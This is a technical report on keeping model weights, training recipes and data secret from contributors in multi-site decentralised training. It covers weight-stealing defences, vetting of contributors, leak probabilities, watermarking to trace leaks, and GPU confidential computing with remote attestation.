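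Current methods look unlikely to recover training text verbatim from a pretraining round of the example run. A developer that fine-tunes on a few hundred confidential documents, in small batches with frequent synchronisation, should assume that the other sites can read them. In either case, the sites also hold the weights, and language models can memorise passages from their training data, especially ones they have seen many times. A contributor could prompt its copy of the model and look for confidential text in the answers.

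An attacker who controls the weights can make gradients easier to read. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* describes an attack called Decepticons, which does this by sending the victim a model with altered weights. In the example run, the attack would work only if the developer let a contributor's update change the shared weights drastically. A check on whether each update lowers the loss, like Covenant-72B's, would make such a change difficult.

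### Architecture and recipe

A developer that accepts that contributors will see its public training text may still want to hide how it builds models. A data-parallel site receives most of that information during normal training.

| Item | How a data-parallel site learns it | Can the developer hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, their widths, vocabulary size | shapes of the weight matrices | no |
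| Attention heads, activation function, position encoding | the training program | no, the site has to run them |
| Tokenizer | the client, if the site prepares its own text | partly, by sending numbered tokens |
| Inner optimiser settings | the site applies them at every step | only by synchronising at every step |
| Learning-rate schedule | the site needs the current value | only the values still to come |
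| Outer optimiser settings | the change in the weights after each round | with difficulty |
| Data mixture | the site's own share of the text | partly, by giving sites different kinds of text |
| Data filters, failed experiments, later training stages | nothing in the client | yes |

The shapes of the weight matrices alone reveal much of a model's architecture, even if the files or matrices are renamed. If the first matrix measures 32,000 by 8,192, the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192. Counting the repeated groups of matrices gives the number of layers. The shapes also show the width of the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. If the key matrix is narrower than the query matrix, the attention heads share keys.

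The shapes of the weight matrices do not reveal some details, such as the number of attention heads or the activation function. A query matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 could belong to a model with 64 heads or 128, and the activation function has no matrix. The machine's owner would look for these details in the program. The developer could scramble the program to make it hard to read, but the owner controls the machine and can watch the calculations as they happen. Hiding the calculations would take protected hardware.

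The *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. If the developer runs it and sends only the numbers, contributors never receive the tokenizer. The developer could also shuffle the numbering, but this is a substitution cipher, in which each token is always replaced by the same number, and a contributor with billions of tokens has ample material for breaking it. If the text came from public web pages, a contributor could match the numbers to documents it already has.

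The inner optimiser is harder to hide because each site uses it to train between synchronisations. Even if the learning rate were buried in the program, a site's owner could work it out by comparing the weights before and after the first step, when AdamW moves almost every weight by an amount close to the learning rate. The developer could hide the optimiser by collecting raw gradients from the sites and applying the updates itself, but it would then have to synchronise at every step, and the example run's links are too slow for that.

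If the developer applies the outer optimiser on its own machines, contributors see only the results. DiLoCo's outer rule has two main settings, a step size and a momentum value. A contributor that knows the average update and the weights before and after several rounds has 72 billion equations from which to estimate them, and could probably do so unless the developer used a more complicated rule.

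The data mixture is the share of the text that comes from each type of source, such as code, books or web pages. A site that receives a random sample of the text can estimate the mixture closely. If 20% of the documents are code, the share of code in a sample of 10,000 documents will usually be between 19% and 21%. The developer can give each site only one type of text, but contributors can then pool their counts to estimate the mixture. A contributor can also compare the cleaned text with the public pages it came from and guess at the filtering rules, but the developer does not send out the filtering program.

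Most of what remains secret is the work done before and after the run. Contributors see the settings the developer chose but not the experiments that led to them. They also learn nothing about later fine-tuning if the developer does it on its own machines. The settings are still valuable to a competitor, who can copy them without repeating the experiments.

Pipeline stages disclose less. A contributor running a middle stage knows the shape of its own layers and can guess that the others are similar, which is a good guess for most current models. It does not see the tokenizer or the text, but it needs the optimiser settings if it updates its own weights.

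### Making stolen pieces incompatible

In a pipeline run that anyone can join, someone could collect the whole model one stage at a time by joining, copying a stage, leaving, and coming back under another name until they had every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, which Pluralis researchers presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, proposes a defence in which the machines keep changing the weights so that stages copied at different times don't work together.

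In a simplified example with single numbers, stage 1 multiplies its output by 3 and stage 2 divides its input by 3, so the model as a whole behaves as before. Later, both factors change from 3 to 15. A thief who copied stage 1 before that change and stage 2 after it has one stage that multiplies by 3 and another that divides by 15, so the signal between them comes out five times too weak.

The real scheme replaces the single number with a large random matrix. At each boundary between stages:

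1. The earlier stage generates a random invertible matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, and sends them to the next stage.
2. The earlier stage multiplies its output weights by T.
3. The later stage multiplies its input weights by T⁻¹.
4. Both stages delete T and T⁻¹.

T and T⁻¹ cancel, so the model gives the same answers. To join stages copied at different times, a thief needs the product of all the matrices applied in between, called the *bridge matrix*. A newcomer learns only the matrices applied while it is present. The network makes newcomers wait for two matrix changes before giving them a stage, so they can't hop between stages fast enough to learn the whole product.

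#### Tests and training costs

To test whether thousands of changes would damage a finished model, the researchers applied 10,000 of them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models' accuracy at predicting text barely changed, as long as each machine kept a high-precision copy of its weights for the calculations.

The training experiments used three sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million parameters, and 1.9 billion tokens of web text. With orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect the numbers, the final loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training at every size. Changing the weights every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. Training failed with matrices that also strongly stretched the numbers.

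The scheme restricts the choice of optimiser, so a developer who relies on AdamW would have to switch. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring discards the plus and minus signs a machine would need to convert that average to the new form. The researchers used Muon, which doesn't keep such an average.

The experiments ran on a single machine with a simulated network, so the overhead could differ on real links. At a hidden size of 8,192, one matrix at 32 bits per number is 268 MB. Sending it over one of the example run's links would take about two seconds, which is acceptable if the changes are infrequent.

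#### Rebuilding the model from mismatched pieces

A thief with a full set of mismatched stages can try to repair the model by training it further. In a simulation with Llama-3.2-1B, each layer was a separate stage, and the layers came from different points in training. The assembled model was initially no better than one with random weights. Training it to a modest standard of text prediction took at least 60% of the tokens that training from scratch would have taken, and a higher standard took about 80%.

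If the 60% figure held for a run the size of Covenant-72B, the repair would use about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, as many as the entire Consilience 40B run. But the experiment may overstate the computation needed to repair a model from a real pipeline. The model tested was mismatched at every layer, whereas a 72-billion-parameter model in seven stages would have only six mismatched boundaries, with dozens of layers intact between them. A thief might also leave the stages unchanged and train only the six bridge matrices. At a hidden size of 8,192, these contain about 400 million parameters in total, less than 1% of the model.

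Another attack needs hardly any training. If the same activations pass through a boundary at two different times, the thief can compare the two versions and solve for the bridge matrix directly. This should rarely happen by accident, since the network processes different text each time, but a thief who also controls an earlier stage could cause it by sending the same fake activations both times. The researchers argue that the network would catch this by comparing a machine's activations with those of other machines at the same stage, but they do not report an experiment on it.

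#### What colluding contributors could do

Stages copied at the same moment always fit together, so contributors who hold a machine at every stage can assemble a working model at any time, despite the matrices. The scheme assumes that any attacker controls only a small fraction of a large pool and that the network assigns machines at random.

The researchers give formulas for the odds. If an attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, each of S stages runs on R machines, and T changes have taken place, the chance of having collected every stage without the scheme is

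[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

With the scheme, the attacker must hold all the stages within three consecutive changes. For any one such window the chance is

[1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S

For seven stages on three machines each, after 300 changes, the formulas give the following odds.

| Attacker's share of machines | Without the scheme | With the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 10% | practically certain | practically certain |

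These odds assume the network keeps reshuffling the machines. The paper recommends leaving each machine at its stage, which would lower the attacker's chances. It acknowledges that protection weakens if a large share of participants are dishonest.

Leaving machines in place creates its own weakness. Step 4 relies on contributors to delete the matrices, and a dishonest one could log them instead. A machine that stayed at stage 2 throughout could record every matrix applied at the boundaries with stages 1 and 3. Three such machines, at stages 2, 4 and 6, would cover all six boundaries of a seven-stage model. Their owners could then convert copies of the other four stages, taken at different times, into matching form. Training would change the weights between copies, but only slightly near the end of the run. The published odds do not cover this case because they assume an attacker knows only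 the matrices from its brief stays.

The scheme's assumptions also don't hold for a developer with a few known partners. If the example run switched to a pipeline of seven stages across its eight sites, each site would control an eighth of the machines, and an attacker's machines would no longer be a small share of a large pool run by strangers. The weights would be safe only if no one could gain control of a site at every stage.

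The scheme protects only the weights, leaving the architecture, settings and training data open. Anyone with enough computing power could use these to train an equivalent model without stealing the weights.

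## Admitting only vetted contributors

A developer that can't hide its model from contributors can try to choose contributors who won't copy it. In the example run, the developer would admit only eight known organisations and check each one before sending it any weights.

### Setting up the group

A developer could borrow much of the US government's procedure for vetting companies that want to do classified work. Such a company needs a *facility clearance* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which checks both the company and its managers.

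Vetting would begin with identity and ownership. DCSA (2025) requires a company to be organised and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and be free of foreign control that conflicts with the national interest. Each company declares its foreign ties on a standard form. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if foreign owners could dominate its management in ways that might harm classified work. In milder cases, DCSA (2024) negotiates conditions, which can include changes to how the company is run. The developer of the example run would want the same information. It should also check whether any two applicants share an owner, who would then control two sites under different names.

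The developer and the site should then sign a contract that specifies which program the site may run, forbids copies, gives the developer a right to inspect, and sets out what the site owes if the model leaks. The developer can recover only what the site can pay. A university department or a start-up could not cover the loss of a model that cost millions to train, so the developer might ask for insurance or a deposit.

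A contract with a company doesn't stop a careless or dishonest employee. In early 2024, someone leaked a 70-billion-parameter model, almost the same size as the one in the example run, belonging to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the leaker was an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, VentureBeat reported. Before a company can get a facility clearance, its key managers need personal clearances, according to the law-firm guide Cooley GO. The developer could ask each site for a short list of the people who can touch or log in to the machines, and screen them every six months, as RAND's SL3 requires for people with access.

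Someone from the developer visits the site to check whether its doors, guards and hardware meet SL3. The inspector could also record the chips' serial numbers and seal the cases. But a visit only shows the state of the site on that day, so a technical proof of what the machine is running would be more useful afterwards.

Between visits, the developer relies on logs of who entered the room, who logged in and how much data left the building. Each entry should go to the developer immediately, so that nobody at the site can delete it. In the example run, a site needs to send only one 72 GB update per round, to a known address, so another large transfer would stand out. The developer could catch an intruder or a rogue technician this way, but the logs would do little against the owner, who can carry a disk out.

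The members also need to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and who can halt the run. The example run's sites receive new weights about every 76 minutes, so if a site waits a day to report an intruder, the intruder could take about 19 newer versions of the model. Heavy penalties for leaks give members a reason to hide them, so the contract might reduce what a member owes if it reports promptly.

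Removing a member mid-run is technically easy. In INTELLECT-1, each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* describes 4 of 12 nodes disappearing at once, which disrupted training enough that the team went back to a checkpoint. The example run could probably lose one site in eight without having to do that. To expel a site, the developer would cancel its credentials and stop sending it updates. The developer could demand written confirmation that the site had deleted its copy of the model, but couldn't verify the deletion. An old copy loses value as the other sites continue training, so expelling a site protects most of the model's eventual value in the first week but almost none in the last.

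### What earlier groups protected

Companies with closed models already trust outsiders with their weights. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Google. These arrangements protect everything the developer wants to keep secret, including the weights, data and recipe. They rely on the developer's control of the software and on a host that would lose a large business if customers stopped trusting it. The developer also needs to vet only one company for each data centre. A group of eight small contributors has none of these advantages.

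Prime Intellect approved the machines used to train INTELLECT-1 but apparently did little to vet the people paying for them, so the run is a weaker precedent than its reputation as an approved-only run suggests. The company's announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that in practice people could contribute only by renting chips that Prime Intellect had selected, through the company's own platform, for about $20 an hour. The run's 30 compute providers included the AI company Hugging Face and people known only by online handles.

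Some of these renters may never have had access to the machines, in which case it was the data centres' staff who could have copied the model. Nodes that joined late downloaded a full checkpoint from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. None of this put a secret at risk, because Prime Intellect meant to publish the model anyway. The admission rule gave the run suitable hardware. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect dropped the restriction and advertised "permissionless contributions". In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research likewise planned to start with a permissioned test network and then open it up.

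The members of MELLODDY, a European project, did have secrets to keep from one another. Ten drug companies jointly trained models that predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. *MELLODDY* (2022), the preprint with the project's results, puts the combined data at more than 2.6 billion measurements, which the companies regarded as trade secrets. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe the arrangement:

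1. Each company kept its data in its own section of a cloud platform, without the names of the tests or the original chemical structures.
2. The model had a shared *trunk*, which all ten trained together, and a private *head* for each company's own predictions.
3. In every round, each company computed a gradient for the trunk, and a server combined the gradients by *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total.
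4. Every company received the updated trunk, and no company shared its head.

Without the third step, an attacker who saw one company's update could have told with over 90% accuracy whether the company had trained on a particular compound. With only the total, a member could still learn that someone in the group had used the compound, but not who. But if one company joined or left by itself, the others could work out its contribution by comparing the totals before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. A developer whose contributors train on their own confidential data would find this rule hard to follow if it needed to expel one member immediately.

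World Pharma Today reported that an outside firm and each company's own IT staff also audited the security of the project's software. All ten companies' models improved, though *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review article, describes the gains as modest. Five drug companies are now piloting a similar scheme called FAITE for antibodies and other biologic drugs, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

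MELLODDY shows that competitors can agree on common software, audits and rules for leaving. It offers no evidence that a group can keep weights from its own members, because every member was supposed to receive the trunk. Its risk analysis also assumed that members would follow the protocol while trying to learn what they could. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company that sabotaged the training would damage its own model most. But a contributor that copied the example run's weights would harm only the developer.

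The facility clearance protects classified information, and the government can prosecute people who disclose it. A developer could not use the scheme for an ordinary commercial model, because a company must first have a legitimate need to see classified material. The process is also slow. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that a company can't apply on its own behalf, and that DCSA receives about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, sends back 67% as incomplete and publishes no processing time. Even this vetting doesn't stop every insider. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked for a defence contractor when he leaked US surveillance secrets in 2013.

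### Group size and the chance of a leak

If each of n sites has the same chance p of leaking the model during the run, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% risk per site, this comes to about 8% for eight sites and 63% for 100. Nobody seems to have measured the real risk for any group of contributors, so the table gives three possibilities.

| Sites | 0.1% risk each | 1% risk each | 5% risk each |
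|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 8% | 34% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

To keep the total risk at 1%, the developer would need each of eight sites to have a risk of about 1 in 800. With 100 sites, the risk at each would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and vetting 100 organisations that thoroughly would be much harder.

A count of the organisations that could leak the weights should include every one that ever holds them. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 nodes at a time but 30 providers over the whole run. If each provider could read the weights and had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%, compared with 13% for a fixed group of 14.

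The sites' risks are also unlikely to be equal. If seven sites each had a 0.1% risk and the eighth had a 5% risk, the total would be 5.7%, nearly all of it from the eighth site. An attacker might also look for the weakest site, so the developer would gain more by dropping it than by improving the other seven.

The risks at different sites are also not independent. The sites run the same training program, and INTELLECT-1 connected all its nodes through a single private-network service. Several sites might also share a cloud provider, maintenance contractor or government. If, in addition to each site's separate 1% risk, there were a 2% chance that an attacker could reach every site through a flaw in the shared software, the total risk for eight sites would rise from 7.7% to 9.6%. Cutting the group to two sites would reduce it to about 4%, but half of that comes from the shared flaw and would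 remain even with fewer sites.

Dependence between sites can also lower the overall risk. If the whole 1% risk at each site came from a single shared flaw, the chance of a leak would be 1% whether there were eight sites or 100. A developer that knows only the 1% figure can't tell how the sites' risks are related.

Shared flaws matter far more in a pipeline run, where a thief needs all the stages. If seven separate owners each held one stage and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that all seven would leak would be 1 in 100 trillion. Adding a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every site would raise that to about 2%. Splitting the model therefore helps only if the sites differ in their software, staff and ownership.

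### Tracing a leak to a member

If the model leaks, the developer needs to know which site was responsible, to expel it and to have a case in court. In ordinary data-parallel training, all sites hold identical weights, so a leaked copy could have come from any of them. Researchers in federated learning have proposed giving each site a slightly different copy.

*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks each member's copy of the model by changing the embedding of a single word. The server first trains one embedding that makes the model give a particular response whenever the marked word appears in the input. It then assigns each member a different trigger word and, in that member's copy, replaces the word's embedding with the trained one. To trace a suspicious model, the server tries every member's word and sees which one produces the response. In Llama-2-7B, a mark changes only 4,096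 of the model's 7 billion weights. The method identified the right member almost every time, even after the researchers had fine-tuned the leaked model or rounded its weights, and it typically reduced accuracy by no more than 1 to 2%.

Zhao and colleagues worked with fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the marks would survive the example run's pretraining. The developer would probably need to refresh them every round. At a hidden size of 8,192, one embedding takes up 16 KB, which is negligible next to a 72 GB update. The mark should mostly cancel out when a site subtracts its final weights from its starting weights. But newcomers could no longer download a checkpoint from another site, as they did in INTELLECT-1, because they would receive that site's mark. The developer would have to send each newcomer its own 144 GB copy, which takes about 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

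#### Members who cooperate or keep the copy private

Zhao and colleagues assume that members don't know about the marks and don't cooperate. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) also treats every member as a potential leaker but relies on keeping the marking secret. Two contributors who suspected marking could compare their copies, which would differ in only two rows of the embedding table. Each would have a clean version of the other's marked row, so they could combine the copies into one without either mark.

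Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, tested marks meant to survive when members combine their copies. Each member receives its own long code, and a combined copy keeps traces of the codes that went into it. In their experiments on classifiers, marks read directly from the weights survived federated training, but marks read from the model's answers could no longer identify the leaker. The developer could therefore trace a model whose weights appear online, but might not be able to trace one that a thief offers only as a paid service.

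Researchers call this cooperation *collusion*. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a different defence against it, using marks that make a model stop working when members merge their copies. This defence might be hard to combine with data-parallel training, which depends on averaging the sites' results.

For models that a thief does offer as a service, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, train secret question-and-answer pairs into each copy. The answer is a plausible but unlikely token, which they pick at random from k candidates. An unrelated model would therefore give the right answer at most one time in k. If a suspect model gets all M answers right, the chance of a false accusation is at most

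exp(−2M(1 − 1/k)²)

With k = 3, the value in their main experiments, ten correct answers reduce this to about 1 in 7,000, and twenty to about 1 in 50 million. The developer should use each pair only once, since a thief who sees the question can block it. Nasery and colleagues fitted 24,576 pairs into an 8-billion-parameter model without noticeably harming it, more than enough for eight sites. But they assume the thief lets the public use the model. If a company or intelligence service ran the copy privately, the developer would have no way to ask it the questions.

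#### Tracing after the loss

Some tracing methods can identify the culprit only after several leaks, which is too late to keep a closed model secret. *FedCIP* (2023) changes the mark every round and lets only some members take part, so each leaked copy narrows the suspects to those who took part. With ten members, five of whom take part in each round, identifying the culprit takes four leaks on average.

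Even a method that traces the first leak can't undo it. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, but The Decoder reported that the model had spread from the forum 4chan and users had tested it widely before Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where it came from. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 even though the company approved researchers for access case by case, CyberScoop reported. According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker had left a personal identifier in the files, yet the download was still available days later.

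Marks are better suited to deterrence. They should work best in a small vetted group, where the developer knows whom each mark identifies and has a contract to enforce. They would not deter a foreign intelligence service or an employee who is about to leave the country.

### Whether a vetted group differs from ordinary multi-site training

Eight known organisations with contracts, inspections and screened staff are arguably just doing ordinary multi-site training. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey, distinguishes decentralised training within an organisation, such as Llama 3, from community-driven training, such as INTELLECT-1. A vetted group is closer to Llama 3 than to a crowd of volunteers, but it is less secure than one company's own sites or one rented data centre because it has eight owners and eight security teams instead of one of each.

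Pooling gives a group more hardware than any single member has, but this is a weak argument for it at the size of the example run. If each site had eight B200 chips, like a Covenant-72B peer, the group would have 64. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 older H100 chips at once. A single cloud provider can supply either number, though it may or may not be cheaper. Pooling makes more sense for universities or national laboratories that each own thousands of chips and don't rent them out.

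MELLODDY had a better reason to exist because its members contributed measurements that nobody could buy. Partners who contribute such valuable data will usually want the finished model in return, as the drug companies did. Co-owning the model gives the partners a reason to guard it from outsiders, but the developer can no longer keep it secret from the partners.

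## Checking a contributor's hardware from a distance

Vetting identifies who runs a machine, and an inspector can see what software it runs on the day of the visit. Some server chips let a developer check the software remotely at any time. They combine confidential computing, which runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), with remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its hardware and software. In the example run, the developer would send each site encrypted weights and release the decryption key only after checking the site's report.

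A server needs this protection on both its main processor (CPU) and its GPU, where most of the training happens. On the CPU, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory so that the host's software can't read it. NVIDIA first released a protected mode for its GPUs in 2023. According to NVIDIA, an H100 that starts in this mode records its firmware, sets up a secure session with its driver inside the CPU's TEE, and can then sign a report of what it recorded.

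### Hardware with a protected mode in late 2026

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and one professional graphics card. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that NVIDIA extended support to more systems on 21 October 2026.

| GPU | System | Main processors |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | one GPU, or a server with eight | AMD Milan or Genoa; Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids |
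| B200, B300 | server with up to eight GPUs | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | one GPU per virtual machine | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | rack of 72 GPUs | NVIDIA Grace |
| HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 | server with eight GPUs | Intel or AMD |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | rack of 72 GPUs | NVIDIA Vera |

Nvidia's Vera Rubin is new. Patrizio (2026) reported on 1 October, in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, that the cloud company CoreWeave had begun to offer it.

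A suitable GPU doesn't qualify if the server's CPU is incompatible. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, requires that the CPU and GPU both support the protected mode and work with each other in it. NVIDIA's list of supported hardware leaves out Intel's fourth-generation Xeon, which many H100 servers contain. The lists also differ in some cases. Lenovo has tested a confidential server with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor, which is newer than the Milan and Genoa chips on NVIDIA's list.

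Every GPU in the server must be in protected mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so a university with an eight-GPU server couldn't lend four and keep the rest for its students.

No consumer card is on the list. The closest, the RTX PRO 6000, qualifies only in its Server Edition. AMD also sells GPUs for AI, but its SEV-SNP protects the main processor's memory, and the weights are in the GPU's memory during training. It is unclear whether any AMD GPU can produce a signed report that a distant developer could rely on, so a cautious developer would exclude them for now.

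Nobody seems to have counted how much contributor hardware these rules exclude, but earlier runs allow a rough estimate. Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter run used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, none of which would qualify. Covenant-72B had 70 or more peers with eight B200s each, or about 560 GPUs if no two peers shared a machine. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s. Across the three runs, the rules would exclude about 70% of the GPUs.

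The excluded share of computing power would be much smaller, since a B200 does the work of many consumer cards. But the estimate assumes that every B200 and H100 was paired with a suitable CPU. Contributors also rented many of these chips from data centres, and among machines people own at home, the excluded share must be close to 100%. Almost all the volunteer computers behind Folding@home, which make decentralised training look promising in theory, would be excluded.

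### The attestation procedure

Before the run, the developer builds the software image that each site will boot and computes its *measurement*. This is a hash, a short number calculated from the software in such a way that any change to the software gives a different number. The developer then encrypts the weights and gives the key to a *key broker*, a server that releases keys only to machines that pass its checks. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describe much the same sequence. For one site in the example run, it would go like this:

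1. **Start.** The site boots the image in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU measures the image as it loads, and the eight GPUs record their firmware and settings.
2. **Fresh challenge.** The virtual machine creates a pair of *transport keys*, one public and one private. It then asks the broker for a challenge, which is a random number that works only once.
3. **Signed reports.** The CPU signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the public transport key. Each GPU signs its own report with a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory.
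4. **Certificate chain.** Each report comes with a certificate for the chip's key. The manufacturer signed that certificate with another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up to a *root certificate* that the broker already holds. The broker checks every signature along the way.
5. **Comparison.** The broker compares the image's measurement with the one the developer approved, and the firmware and driver versions with the manufacturer's list of good values.
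6. **Revocation check.** The broker asks whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any of the certificates, for example because someone extracted a chip's key.
7. **Key release.** If everything passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the public transport key and sends it. Only the virtual machine that made the request has the private key to open it.

In simplified form, the CPU's report is

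report = Sign(chip's key; measurement, hash(challenge, public transport key))

The hash includes the challenge so that the site's owner can't save a report from a clean start, change the software, and then send the old report. It includes the transport key so that the owner can't submit a genuine report but have the broker send the weights' key to a different program.

### Who the developer has to trust

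The procedure removes the site's owner and system administrators from the list of people the developer must trust. Several others stay on it.

| Step | Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | AMD or Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU | a design flaw lets the host read protected memory or change a measurement |
| Challenge | whoever runs the broker | the broker accepts the same challenge twice |
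| Signed reports | the chip makers and their factories | someone copies a signing key and signs reports for a machine that doesn't exist |
| Certificate chain | the chip makers' certificate offices | they certify a key that belongs to no real chip |
| Comparison | the chip makers for firmware, the developer for its own image | flawed firmware stays on the list of good values |
| Revocation check | the chip makers | they don't know that a key has leaked |
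| Key release | whoever runs the broker | an employee releases the key by hand |

The developer can shorten the list by running the broker itself. It can also use outside services for some of the checks. *NVIDIA Attestation* (2026), a summary of the company's documentation, lists one service that verifies reports, one that supplies reference values and one that gives the status of certificates. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, used Intel's verification service to check both CPUs and GPUs in what it calls one of the first production deployments on B200 servers. These services are convenient, but their operators could approve a bad machine.

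The developer has to trust the chip makers whatever else it does. NVIDIA designs the GPU, installs its signing key, writes its firmware and publishes the values that a check should accept. All three chip makers are American, which may worry developers outside the United States more. If all eight sites depend on the same NVIDIA GPU, a flaw in its design would affect them all at once, and choosing better partners wouldn't reduce that risk.

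### What the approved program must do

A satisfactory report identifies the program that the site is running, but it doesn't show that the program keeps its data confidential. If the developer's own software image saved unencrypted checkpoints to the site's disk, the machine would pass every check and the owner could copy the files.

NVIDIA has published a design for running closed models on customers' own machines, but it covers inference, the use of a finished model. A training program must also release updates. In the example run, it would encrypt each update inside the TEE for the developer's machines or for other sites that had passed the same check. It would have to encrypt checkpoints the same way. The developer would also want to review the program's error logs, since a crash report can contain pieces of memory.

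The developer should also repeat the check during training, because attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, and training lasts for weeks. In the example run, the sites exchange updates about every 76 minutes. At each exchange, the broker could require a new report and release a key that opens only the next set of weights. A site that stopped passing the check would get no further versions.

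### Firmware that differs from site to site

A single data-centre operator can install the same firmware everywhere, but eight owners buy different servers and update them on different days, so the developer has to decide which firmware versions to accept.

NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* explains why the developer can't approve all B200 servers at once. A configuration that works with one GPU generation, link type, driver or firmware version doesn't automatically cover another, because changing any of these can affect both security and speed. For every deployment, NVIDIA wants a record of the server model, the CPU's protected mode, the number and type of GPUs, the firmware, the memory, the network adapters and the tests the machine passed. Even servers from one company can differ. Lenovo tested one with firmware 1.7.0 and a 570-series driver, and another with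 firmware 1.8.1 and a 580-series driver.

Some firmware updates cannot be reversed. According to the notes in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper server (the generation of the H100 and H200) that moves to firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the developer had approved only 1.7.1 and a site's technician installed 1.8.0 overnight, the site could not take part in the run until the developer had tested and approved the new version. To avoid this, the developer might prefer to specify one server model and forbid unannounced updates. Eight vetted partners could accept those terms, but in an open run with hundreds of participants, the developer would have to maintain a much longer list of approved configurations.

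Suppose NVIDIA fixes a security flaw and only five of the eight sites install the fix. If the developer expels the other three immediately, it loses 37.5% of its computing power. If it gives them a week to catch up, anyone who can exploit the flaw at one of those sites can still reach all the weights. elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model is only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that hold it. This is literally true in data-parallel training, because every site holds all the weights.

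### Joining and leaving during the run

Each new machine must pass the whole procedure. Workers joined Pluralis's Agora run about once every 86 minutes, a rate a broker could easily handle. People have to step in only when a machine's configuration isn't on the approved list or when a machine that used to pass no longer does.

The program also has to check who is asking for the model. A new node could still download its checkpoint from another node, as in INTELLECT-1, if it passed the check first and the sending node encrypted the checkpoint for that machine. It would be simpler to let any site pass on the encrypted file, since a new node can't open it without the broker's key.

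When a site leaves, the broker can refuse it new keys, but the site's virtual machine keeps the old ones in protected memory until someone shuts it down. If the developer changes the key each round, the remaining seven sites continue with keys that the departed site never had. The departed site's owner may keep the encrypted files it received earlier but can't open them without the old keys, which it could get if it found a way into the TEE while the machine was still running.

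### Proving that many chips form one system

Eight valid GPU reports don't prove that the eight GPUs are in the same server. In a *relay attack*, a dishonest owner installs an unprotected GPU that forwards the broker's challenge to a genuine one in another building, then returns the genuine GPU's answer. In a *substitution attack*, the owner swaps one component for another during or after the check. The verifier therefore needs evidence that ties each GPU to the CPU it works with and to the other GPUs in the system.

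The check also has to include the parts between the GPUs. Eight H100s exchange data through four switch chips over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for this generation checks the switches as well as the GPUs, but for speed it doesn't encrypt the traffic on NVLink. The B200 and B300 do encrypt it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends secure start-up and attestation for every processor in the data centre that runs an operating system. These include network processors and the small management computer that lets an administrator restart a server remotely. Most contributors would already have access to that management computer.

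NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack gives a developer more hardware to check. It contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 separate computers, and NVIDIA presents all of them and their connections as a single security domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) called it the first rack-scale system with confidential computing throughout, including encryption on every internal connection. This design lets a developer spread a model too big for eight GPUs across the rack while keeping it on protected hardware.

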